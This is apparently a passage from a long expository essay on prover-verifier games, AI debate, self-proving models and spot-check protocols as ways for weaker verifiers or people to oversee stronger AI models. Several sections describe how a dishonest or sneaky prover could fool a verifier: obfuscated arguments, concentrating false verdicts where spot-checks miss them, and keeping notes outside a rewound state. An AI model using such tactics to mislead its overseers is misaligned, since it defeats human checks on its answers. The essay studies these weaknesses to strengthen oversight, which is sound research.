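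In a zero-knowledge protocol, the verifier learns whether the claim is true and nothing else. To train for this, Hammond and Adam-Day add a second verifier, which tries to extract additional information from the prover, and a third, which tries to produce similar transcripts without interacting with the prover. If the imitation is good, the real transcripts can't have revealed much, and the prover's loss falls. In the proof that two graphs differ, the accomplices who could make up a convincing transcript played this third verifier's role. This training could be used to stop people from copying a model by questioning it.

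Merlin-Arthur classifiers come from interpretability research. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), Wäldchen and colleagues have a classifier, Arthur, classify an image from a part that a prover selects. Merlin selects parts that lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects parts that lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the part, and he may answer "not sure", which gains Morgana nothing. If Merlin always showed the sea in pictures of boats and the sky in pictures of islands, Arthur could classify every picture without seeing a boat or an island. Morgana defeats this code by showing him the sea from a picture of an island. Wäldchen and colleagues took these roles from interactive proofs. They are much the same as those of the helpful and sneaky provers that Kirchner and colleagues introduced two years later.

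### A valid protocol that the prover abandons

Anil and colleagues found that verifier-leading equilibria correspond to complete and sound protocols, but only if the verifier never errs, which limits their game to NP. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore allow errors, and call a protocol valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. Their Proposition 7 states that, once errors are allowed, a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium, or an equilibrium without being valid.

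The counterexample in their appendix uses the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the claim to check is that the number is odd. The prover has three strategies, which can be called cautious, bold and literal. The cautious prover sends 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. The bold prover does the same, except that it sends 2 for the number 2. The literal prover sends the number itself. (The appendix's table of strategies reverses the cautious prover's messages, but its formula gives the ones used here.)

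The verifier can mix three rules: accept the messages 1 and 2, accept the messages 0 and 1, or accept anything. The first rule fails when the bold prover sends 2, and the other two accept the message 0, which every prover sends for the number 0. Since every rule makes errors, the verifier has to choose between them at random. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. The table shows each prover's message and the probability that the verifier accepts it.

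| Number | Odd? | Cautious | Bold | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 (3/8) | 0 (3/8) | 0 (3/8) |
| 1 | Yes | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 2 | No | 0 (3/8) | 2 (5/8) | 2 (5/8) |
| 3 | Yes | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 3 (0) |

The cautious prover gets every true claim accepted, so the completeness error is 0. No prover gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, so the soundness error is 5/8. The two errors sum to less than 1, so the cautious prover and this verifier form a valid protocol.

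They are not in equilibrium, however, because the cautious prover can lower its average loss by becoming bold. The 2021 loss is −log of the probability of acceptance. Under this loss, the cautious prover loses 0.98 on each even number and nothing on the odd ones, while the bold prover loses 0.98 on the number 0 and 0.47 on the number 2. If each even number comes up a fifth of the time, the average losses are 0.39 for the cautious prover and 0.29 for the bold one. The literal prover's loss is infinite because the verifier never accepts the message 3.

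The switch does little harm, because the definition of soundness already allows an error of 5/8. With the bold prover, the error reaches that limit but does not exceed it. The original theorem leaves no room for such error, because its verifier never accepts a false claim.

For the other direction, Hammond and Adam-Day make the number 3 very common. They argue that only the literal prover can get 3 accepted, so the verifier has to encourage that strategy by accepting almost anything, and the resulting equilibrium is invalid. This half of the proof doesn't work as printed, because all three rules accept the message 1, which the cautious and bold provers send for 3. With the strategies as defined, the verifier does best by mixing its first two rules equally. It then accepts every true claim and half of the false ones, which is valid.

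The claim is still plausible, because a verifier that minimises its average loss will do worse on rare inputs to do better on common ones. A small example shows this without a prover's help. Suppose there are four claims: a true one and a false one that are rare, and two false ones that are common. The verifier can mix three rules. Rule A accepts the true claim and one of the common false claims, rule B accepts the true claim and the other common false claim, and rule C accepts only the rare false claim.

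| Claim | How often it comes up | Accepted under half A, half B | Accepted under 20% A, 20% B, 60% C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, rare | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| False, rare | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| False, common (two claims) | 40% each | 50% | 20% |
| **Average loss of the verifier** | | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The even mix of A and B is valid, with errors of 0 and 0.5. The mix in the last column has the lowest average loss possible with these rules, but both its errors are 0.6, and it accepts the rare false claim more often than the true one.

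### Worst-case loss restores the match

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the theorem by changing the losses. For a given prover and verifier, let W₁ be the highest probability of a wrong verdict on any true claim, and W₀ the highest probability of a wrong verdict on any false claim. These are worst cases over all inputs, however rare. The losses in their protocol are

verifier: L_v = W₁ + W₀

prover: L_p = W₁ − W₀

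As in the 2021 game, both players want true claims accepted but disagree about false ones. The verifier's loss is now the sum of the completeness error and the soundness error. In the example above, this loss is 0.5 for the valid mix and 1.2 for the invalid one, so the verifier chooses the valid mix.

Theorem 8 states that if a problem has any valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. The equilibria have to be approximate because exact ones would include only the protocols with the smallest errors, whereas a protocol is valid as long as its errors sum to less than 1. The proof therefore sets each player's tolerance, which is how far it may fall short of its best result, according to how far the best achievable result lies below 1. In the game with four numbers, the cautious prover's loss is now −3/8 and the bold prover's is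 −5/8. The difference of 1/4 is within the tolerance, so the cautious prover no longer has to switch.

Because the losses are built from the two errors, the theorem nearly restates the definition of an interactive proof, and Hammond and Adam-Day call the correspondence straightforward to show. The theorem does provide a target for training, but they add that finding such an equilibrium is far from straightforward, for two reasons.

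One is the worst-case loss. Machine learning normally minimises average loss because a sample of inputs gives a good estimate of it, but the sample may reveal nothing about the worst case. Consider a verifier that is right on all but one in 10,000 inputs and always wrong on that one. Its average loss is 0.0001 and its worst-case loss is 1, and a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of finding no error. Such rare failures matter more when inputs aren't random. In the running example, the prover writes the program that the verifier has to check, so a hostile prover can search for the one that fools the verifier.

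Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which low average loss is enough. The worst case in the training data must be close to the worst case overall, and the strategy with the lowest average loss on that data must also be nearly optimal on the data's worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the first condition holds when, for every strategy, the loss changes only gradually between similar inputs, and the sample is large enough to include something close to every input. Program code fits the assumption of gradual change poorly, because changing a few characters can make a correct program wrong.

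Another remedy is to add an adversary that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the players do worst. Proposition 10 shows that this leaves the equilibria unchanged. The remedy requires an adversary that can find those inputs, which is much of the original difficulty.

The other reason is the order of play. For the verifier to lead, the prover has to be close to its best reply at all times, so the prover should learn faster than the verifier. Anil and colleagues had given the extra learning steps to the verifier. The verifier should also account for how the prover's reply will change, which involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight of the prover. Anil and colleagues had avoided this calculation because of the amount of computation it requires. Approximations that need less computation exist but may fail to converge.

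### Matching points and finding bugs

The experiments compared the protocols under ordinary training and used none of these more advanced methods. Whether the theorems match what happens in training remains untested.

In one experiment on 10,000 pairs of graphs, each graph with 7 to 11 points, the verifier had to decide whether the two graphs in a pair were isomorphic. Both players were graph neural networks, which pass information along the lines of a graph, one step per layer. The prover had five layers and the verifier two, so Hammond and Adam-Day could calculate an upper limit on how well the verifier could do alone. Messages could only name points, not describe a whole relabelling.

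With one prover and many rounds, the verifier learned to classify the isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. None of the other protocols improved on the baseline. The task has a simple questioning strategy in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and the prover has to name a matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask questions in the one-message protocol, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

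Hammond and Adam-Day also compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages, using verifiers of different sizes. The trained prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to use the prover's answers. When they tried the zero-knowledge protocol on this task, they found that a stronger penalty for revealing information roughly correlated with less leakage.

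The second experiment is closer to real use. It used APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with human solutions and automatic tests. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters.

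GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers. In the protocol with one prover and many rounds, the prover always argued that the program was correct, in answers of at most 150 words. The verifier asked questions until it was ready to decide. Training took eight rounds of *expert iteration*, in which the models play many games and each then learns from the games where it did well. As in the 2024 experiment, each training round restarted from the original weights.

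All the protocols did modestly better on new problems than a verifier trained to judge alone. The many-round protocols with one prover and with two separated provers had the largest gains in accuracy, around 11%. To approximate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten games for each test item and counted the items the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these than the lone verifier, and the one with separated provers had the fewest. This measure covers only items in the test set and provers that had finished training, so it is weak evidence of how the verifier would handle inputs that an attacker might find.

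Part of the 11% advantage arose because the original training scheme had trained the lone-verifier baseline badly. The lone verifier and the debate judge rejected too many programs from the start. Because they learned only from their correct verdicts, which were mostly rejections, training strengthened this bias. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in 80% of games at first, reducing that share to zero over time. The lone verifier's accuracy rose a great deal, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. Worst-case performance improved under every protocol, especially debate.

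Debate may have been at a disadvantage in this task because one of its provers argues for rejection, and it is easier to argue that a program contains a bug than that it contains none.

The results only partly match the complexity ranking. The protocols with many rounds did best, which fits the ranking. But debate did worse than the one-prover protocol, although both belong to the same class, and the protocol with separated provers was only about as accurate as the one-prover protocol, although it belongs to a larger class. The ranking also can't explain the graph experiment. A relabelling is a short proof of isomorphism, so one message is enough in principle, but the one-message protocol failed because its messages were too short to hold the proof.

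A complexity class describes how a protocol scales with problem size, assuming perfect play. The experiments used problems of limited size and players that were far from perfect, and whether a program does what a paragraph asks isn't a decision problem with a known class. The experiments do give some evidence that a weaker model judges programs better after questioning a stronger one, even one trained to defend every program. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the stronger model's answers and how much from the extra text the verifier works through before deciding. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against reading their work as a guarantee of safety. They also share the worry, raised by Irving and colleagues about debate, that such training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one.

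### Verifiers whose soundness is proved

Complexity theorists instead trained only the prover, and kept the verifier as a program that people wrote and analysed.

An early version is PAC verification, from *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021). PAC, or "probably approximately correct", is a standard criterion for successful learning. It requires that, with high probability, the learner's rule makes almost as few errors as the best rule in a given family. In PAC verification, an untrusted prover must convince the verifier that a rule it has learned meets this criterion. A user could then delegate learning to someone else, which is worthwhile if checking the result takes less data or effort than learning. The guarantee covers the rule's average performance, not whether its answer to a particular question is right.

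*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses that gap. It starts with a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Even if he knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, he can't tell whether this answer is correct. A *self-proving model* gives its answer and then proves it correct to a fixed verifier, which may send queries over several rounds.

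The verifier has to be sound in the usual sense, with an error of at most s, even against a prover that has read its program. The model's own quality is a matter of averages. Its *verifiability* is the probability, over questions drawn from some distribution, that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it:

ver = Pr[ V accepts the model's answer y to question x ].

High verifiability implies high accuracy. The verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, so a model with verifiability β is right with probability at least β − s. If the verifier accepts 95% of a model's answers and s is 1%, at least 94% of its answers are correct. The converse is false, because a model may answer correctly without being able to prove its answers.

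Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates transcripts in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it interacts with the verifier and learns from the exchanges that the verifier accepts. They prove that transcript learning converges, but only under assumptions that include convexity, which deep networks don't satisfy. The theory guarantees that the verifier catches wrong answers, but whether a real model learns to prove its correct answers has to be tested by experiment.

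Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. This problem has very short proofs. To show that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, the prover can give the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can exceed 6. A prover that claimed 3 instead could not produce a matching equation, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. This is a toy task, like those of 2021, but here the soundness of the verifier follows from arithmetic, so nobody has to test it by attacking it.

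Amit and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. The two are similar in that a program decides which attempts earn a reward. But many of the programs used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only compare the model's answer with a known one. This works during training, but it can't check the answer to a new question, which a self-proving model's verifier has to do.

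With a fixed, sound verifier, a badly trained prover fails to prove some of its correct answers, and the user has to ask again or find a better model. Wrong answers still get through with probability at most s. With a learned verifier, bad training can also weaken soundness. Attacks like those run by Anil and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues may reveal this weakness, but they can't rule it out. A fixed verifier also makes the sneaky prover unnecessary, because the verifier isn't being trained to resist attacks.

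*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also contrasts prover-verifier games, which have mainly been used to train models, with self-proving models, whose answers are checked one at a time when people use them. A learned verifier could also be used to check individual answers, but when it accepted one, there would be no proved bound on the error.

Someone has to write a fixed verifier, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer and a proof system for that definition. By Shamir's theorem, such systems exist for every problem in PSPACE, which covers a vast range of mathematical questions. No such system exists for checking whether a program does what a paragraph of English asks. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use learned verifiers. They hypothesize that proof systems will scale best to real machine learning if the verifier can learn the protocol from examples.

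## When human judgment is part of the proof

For many tasks, the only available definition of a correct answer is one that a competent person would approve, and nobody can write that approval as a formula. Some, but not all, theorems about provers and verifiers still hold for these tasks.

### A lawyer as an oracle

Suppose an AI model drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, and the contract is acceptable if a lawyer would approve every clause. A program can do the mechanical part of the check by showing each clause to the lawyer and combining the verdicts. But it receives only a yes or a no for each clause and has no access to the lawyer's reasoning.

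Complexity theorists would treat the lawyer as an oracle, a fixed function O that answers every question in a single step, however hard. An oracle can also represent a laboratory test or a web search.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle O, whatever O is. For example, NP contains P because a verifier that can solve a problem quickly on its own can ignore the prover's message. If the problem involves an oracle, the verifier can still do this, querying O when needed. The argument doesn't depend on how O finds its answers, so it holds whether O is a lawyer, a database or a table of random bits.

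### Why IP = PSPACE fails with an oracle

The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x;
- "x and y" becomes xy;
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy.

When x and y are 0 or 1, the arithmetic agrees with the logic. But the polynomials also have values at other numbers. With x = 3 and y = 5, "x or y" becomes 3 + 5 − 15 = −7, which has no logical meaning but is useful to the verifier. Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most 10, agree at no more than 10 points. If a prover sends the wrong polynomial and the verifier compares it with the right one at a random point out of a million, the lie escapes with probability at most 1 in 100,000. (The actual protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

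Now suppose the formula contains a lawyer's verdict O(x, y) on a contract with two optional clauses, where x and y record whether each clause is included. The verifier would need to know O(3, 5), but no lawyer can review a contract in which the first clause has the value 3. One can construct a polynomial that matches the lawyer's verdicts on the four real contracts:

O(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + O(0,1)(1 − x)y + O(1,0)x(1 − y) + O(1,1)xy.

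Evaluating it at (3, 5) takes all four verdicts. With 100 optional clauses, it would take 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts, more than the verifier can collect. The verifier also can't accept the prover's value without checking it.

With an oracle, the theorem itself can be false, so a cleverer proof wouldn't help. In a 1994 paper cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Richard Chang, Benny Chor and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, a randomly chosen oracle leaves some problems in PSPACE without an interactive proof.

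DEBATE = PSPACE still holds when the formula includes human judgment, because the judge only evaluates the formula at actual values of its variables. Suppose the question is whether a clause can be worded so that a lawyer would approve the contract whatever amendment the other side adds. Alice picks the wording x, Bob picks the amendment y, and the lawyer reads only the resulting contract. If both play optimally, the outcome correctly answers the question for any lawyer.

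### Must a proof result relativise?

In 2025, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, turned this difference into a general rule, which Chen and colleagues quote: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The reasoning is that the verifier in AI safety is ultimately a person, and people can answer questions but can't be rewritten as polynomials. A theorem whose proof depends on that rewriting therefore gives no assurance when the verifier is a person.

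The rule doesn't apply to tasks that don't depend on human judgment, such as computing a greatest common divisor. It also doesn't apply to a neural network trained to predict human verdicts, because anyone who has the network's weights can write it out as arithmetic. Cryptographers can already prove that a neural network, even a large language model, produced a given output, according to the survey of related work in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026). But such a proof would only establish what the network predicts about a contract, and the lawyer might disagree with that prediction.

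The claim that theorems must relativise is also too strong for tasks that people judge. A theorem that relativises has to hold for every oracle, including one whose answers are random. Human verdicts have patterns. For example, a lawyer who approves a clause will usually still approve it after one harmless word is changed. A theorem that held only for oracles with such patterns would not relativise, but it could still be useful.

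Relativising is not enough either. In these theorems, the oracle O gives the same answer every time, and its answers define what is correct. Human judges disagree with one another and share biases. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists as an open problem whether a debate protocol can block questions that exploit systematic human bias. The theorems also assume that the provers can query O, so in practice models must predict human verdicts very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models' ability.

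### Debate with few human judgments

The 2018 debate theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and can still beat an opponent with unlimited time, while the verifier needs far less time than either.

In this setting, a known procedure of T steps leads to the answer, and some steps require asking a person a question.

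1. Prover A carries out the procedure, predicting the person's answers, and writes down every step.
2. Prover B carries out the same procedure and names a step where A went wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step. If it is a human judgment, the verifier asks a real person.

If A is honest, any step B points to will pass. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and B can find it by repeating the work. In the contract example, each prover predicts 10,000 verdicts, and the lawyer reads one clause. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

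This protocol relies on cross-examination, which in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition also lets the verifier read selected parts of a transcript. Without cross-examination, the provers repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, and A describes the computation's state at each midpoint. A million-step procedure takes 20 halvings. The number of human judgments is still fixed, but the verifier's time grows with the memory the procedure uses.

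Human verdicts vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each answer from O as random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If B objects, human raters look at the study. A wins if the share of raters who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%, and B wins otherwise.

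When answers are random, many small errors in A's probabilities can add up to a wrong result. The theorem therefore requires that if every verdict's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. K is about 1 when the result is a single person's verdict, but it can be as high as 1,000 when 1,000 people must all approve.

The number of human judgments then grows with K² and no longer depends on T, but it can still be very large. In the protocol as printed, the verifier takes 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed verdict, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million judgments. The constants in such proofs are rarely the smallest possible, so a working system might need fewer. As printed, though, the protocol saves human effort only on enormous tasks.

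People give these judgments only during training. When the trained model is in use, B still looks for errors, and users trust A's answer if B raises no objection. This works only if B can repeat A's work. The procedure must be short enough that a polynomial-time prover can carry it out in full and a person with enough patience could check it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 what can go wrong when an argument is too long to repeat. Suppose N is a 200-digit product of two secret 100-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so Bob can be sure she is wrong.

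Alice argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. To support this, she splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he challenges the wrong half, he attacks a true claim and loses. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 330 halvings, so he has almost no chance of guessing right every time. Cross-examining Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the divisor is.

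Here, the judge could run the fast test too. Most difficult questions have no such test, and the judge only hears Bob insist that the argument contains a flaw he can't find. If the judge sides with Bob, he can use the same complaint to defeat every true claim that needs a long argument. If the judge sides with Alice, the judge will also accept false claims. In this *obfuscated arguments problem*, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, a dishonest prover can produce in polynomial time an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by excluding such arguments. A full list of the numbers Alice claims to have ruled out would have up to 10¹⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could write it down or repeat the work.

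In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

Suppose Alice splits the range into 1,000 parts, and Bob thinks each is equally likely to contain the smaller prime. He gives each subclaim "there is no divisor here" a probability of 99.9%, but still says that one of the thousand is false. Alice can show that one of his estimates is badly wrong only if she knows more than he does about where the divisor is.

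This protection makes some true claims harder to defend. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 subclaims, all true, and Bob again gives each one a probability of 99.9%. Each estimate is only 0.1 percentage points too low, which is too little for Alice to dispute successfully. But if the subclaims were independent, the whole claim would then have a probability of only 37%. The theorem therefore assumes *stability*, which roughly means that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. A conclusion supported by several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but one that needs every step of a long argument to hold generally can't.

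If the condition holds, the prover's claims are correct most of the time in equilibrium. AISI lists several remaining difficulties. Most real arguments contain at least one unstable step, such as the initial interpretation of the question. The theorems assume that everyone knows which steps these are, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Evidence that looks independent may come from a single source. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. The protocol also drops the counterarguments that the original debate was built on.

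### One flipped answer among a million

Chen and colleagues, in their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, return to a single prover. They start from a limit on single-prover methods that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which every answer from the oracle is independent and random. For some computations of t steps, no single prover can convince a verifier whose number of oracle queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the two exchange many messages and cheating provers have only polynomial time.

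For example, suppose the oracle has answered a million yes-or-no questions, and the prover claims that the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer changes whether the claim is true. If the number is odd, a cheating prover can pick a question at random, pretend its answer was the opposite, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would.

A verifier that makes 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of asking the question whose answer the cheating prover changed. Otherwise, the conversation is identical to an honest one about an oracle with that answer flipped. Such an oracle is just as likely as the real one, and a complete protocol must accept the honest proof about it, so the verifier accepts the false claim too. A second, honest prover would defeat the cheat by pointing to the question with the changed answer.

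### Checking 500 answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this theorem in two ways. One is to consider only *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers doesn't change its result. Counting the yes answers isn't robust, because changing a single answer changes the count. The winner of an election decided by 80% to 20% is robust, because more than 30% of the votes would have to change to reverse the result.

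To support a false result in a robust computation, a prover must answer more than a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, so random checks can catch it. The paper's simplest protocol for this setting has three steps.

1. The prover lists every question and answer in the computation and sends the verifier a *hash* of the list. This is a short fingerprint that makes it practically impossible to change the list later.
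2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the result and the questions follow from the input and the listed answers.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle the same questions.

Suppose ε is 1%, the list contains a million human judgments, and the verifier checks 500. If the result is false, more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong. The chance that a single check finds no error is then below 0.99, and the chance that all 500 find none is below 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With 1,000 checks, this falls to about 0.004%. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on the length of the list. If ε were 0.1%, the verifier would need about 5,000 checks to reach the same 0.7%.

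The prover can cheat on the questions as well as the answers. Suppose the task is to decide whether a lawyer would approve most clauses of a contract, and many clauses are bad. A dishonest prover could replace the bad clauses in its list with harmless ones from another contract and correctly report that the lawyer approves them. All 500 checks of the answers would pass, so the verifier also has to confirm that the listed questions are the ones the computation requires for this contract.

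The second step of the protocol solves this problem. Once the listed answers replace the oracle, the rest of the computation is ordinary logic, so standard proof methods work on it even though they don't relativise. The protocol thus separates the human judgments, which the verifier samples, from everything else, which the prover can prove.

Chen and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on cryptography. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the prover can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that the sampled questions come from the input. If some do, the verifier has to work backwards through the levels of questions. The prover must also send checksums of its lists at the start. Otherwise, it could see which entries the verifier requests and then choose among several nearly correct lists.

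| Setting | Sound against | Oracle queries | May questions depend on earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no cryptography | Any prover | Proportional to 1/ε | No |
| Robust, d levels of questions, no cryptography | Any prover | Roughly proportional to d/ε | Yes |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial-time provers | Proportional to 1/ε | Yes |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | Yes |

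The last row shows Chen and colleagues' other way around the impossibility theorem. It drops the robustness condition but requires the oracle itself to be a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes all its questions in polynomials G and all its answers in a polynomial F, and commits to them. The verifier picks a random point u and checks whether F(u) = O(G(u)). One query is enough, because different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. The construction used for the lawyer's four verdicts can also turn a database into such an oracle. But a lawyer can't answer a question at a random point, so this method doesn't cover human judgment. Chen and colleagues see it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

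### Which human judgments are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a result that changes when a few of their answers change isn't very meaningful. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Their own main example, which they borrow from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doesn't fit this well. It is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one clause out of 10,000 is bad, 500 random checks miss it 95% of the time. Asking more people about each clause doesn't solve the problem. With 101 lawyers per clause, there are 1,010,000 verdicts, and a dishonest prover has to falsify only 51 of them, about 0.005%, to make the bad clause pass. Catching that with the same 0.7% chance of failure would take about 100,000 random checks,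 ten times the 10,000 one lawyer would need to read the whole contract.

Majority votes protect against honest mistakes, which are scattered over many questions. The definition of robustness also has to cover a prover that puts all its false answers where they matter most. Spot-checks therefore suit questions about overall quality, such as whether at least 90% of the clauses are clear, provided the true share isn't close to 90%. Doubly-efficient debate works better for questions that a single flaw can decide, because an honest opponent can point to the flaw.

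### Rewound provers and signed answers

Two papers from October 2026 extend this work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save and restore its state. The verifier asks the model one question, returns it to the saved state, and asks the next. Each answer is then independent of the other questions, as when a verifier questions provers in separate rooms. Rewinding replaces the hash, so the protocol is sound against any prover and needs no cryptography. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

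Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a version of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The oracle was a network that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million random selections of pixels from one image. At every size, the verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 queries, measured over about 50 images, to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to below one in a trillion. It ran faster than direct calculation only above about seven million selections, partly because looking up the network's answers in a table took almost no time. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct calculation.

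The test shows that the protocol runs, but only on an easy case. Guan and colleagues used images on which about 80% of the selections typically agreed with the result. A verifier with no prover could poll about 115 random selections and reach similar certainty. A prover becomes valuable when the computation is more complicated than a vote, for instance when later questions depend on earlier answers.

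Chiesa and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. A physician, for example, would sign each judgment about a patient's records. The prover can then show that the answers it uses came from the oracle. The verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation, but it does have to trust the signer. The method reduces the verifier's work, but the physician still has to give and sign every judgment that the computation uses. This is a serious limitation for training AI systems, where human time is the main constraint.

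### Checkability training on tasks that people judge

Kirchner and colleagues could use a program to compare each final answer with the known one, so they didn't need an oracle. For a task that people judge, human verdicts would have to replace the known answers.

The 2021 and 2024 theorems about which equilibria are complete and sound still hold after this change, because they don't depend on how anyone establishes the right answer. But they assume that a complete and sound verifier is available. One certainly exists if a person can check a whole solution step by step, since the definition of NP also works with an oracle. This verifier uses one human judgment for each step that needs judging. Barbara and colleagues proved that no method with a single prover can reduce that number for every computation and every oracle.

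In practice, the verifier in checkability training would be a model that predicts the human verdict instead of asking for it. A model couldn't predict a random oracle, but it can learn patterns in human verdicts, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule the method out. Soundness would still depend on how accurate those predictions are, particularly for solutions that a sneaky prover has written to mislead, and no theorem guarantees that accuracy.

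Human labels would also weaken the training itself. In the 2024 method, a wrong solution that fools the verifier in one round is labelled wrong and used to train the verifier in the next. If people supply the labels and the solution fools them too, it is labelled correct instead. The verifier then learns to accept the trick, and further rounds reinforce the mistake.

Spot-checks could provide a better guarantee for robust tasks. The prover would have to list the separate judgments behind its answer, people would check a random sample of them, and the verifier would confirm that the list contained the right questions. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can learn to produce such a list. Chen and colleagues did not implement their protocols, and Guan and colleagues used an ordinary program as the prover. AISI's agenda still includes the open questions of which problems allow provable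 guarantees for prover-verifier games and how closely those problems resemble real uses.

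## What the papers cite, and what the citations show

Theorems can show that checkability training resembles an interactive proof or a debate, but not where the idea came from. The related-work sections and reference lists in the papers that developed the method are more direct evidence. They need careful reading, because researchers cite earlier work for several reasons, and not always because it influenced them.

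### Five uses of a citation

Some citations supply a definition. When Hammond and Adam-Day define an interactive proof, they cite Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's 1985 paper and a 2001 textbook by Goldreich. Their work depends on the definition, but they could have taken it from many other books.

A citation is harder to replace when it supplies a theorem used in a proof. Chen and colleagues build their protocols from older ones, including one that Joe Kilian published in 1992. If Kilian's result were false, some of their proofs would fail. The oldest example comes from Amit and colleagues, who cite Étienne Bézout's 1779 treatise. Their verifier for greatest common divisors relies on a theorem of his.

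Papers also cite earlier work to explain their motivation, to draw a contrast, or only to acknowledge that related work exists. Chen and colleagues cite the 2021 and 2024 papers on prover-verifier games only to acknowledge them. They list both among five works that apply interactive proofs to trust in machine learning, and they discuss only one of the five, the paper on self-proving models.

We can tell these uses apart by asking what would have to change in a paper if the cited work had never appeared. The paper would lose a proof without a theorem it uses, but it would stay the same without a work it only acknowledges. Contrasts are harder to judge, because a paper may rely heavily on the work it contrasts itself with. Chen and colleagues say in their title that they want to avoid debate, but research on debate gave them the requirement that theorems relativise, the closest model for their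 treatment of human judgment as an oracle, and the example of the legal contract, which they credit in a footnote.

### A textbook, a primer and a recorded lecture

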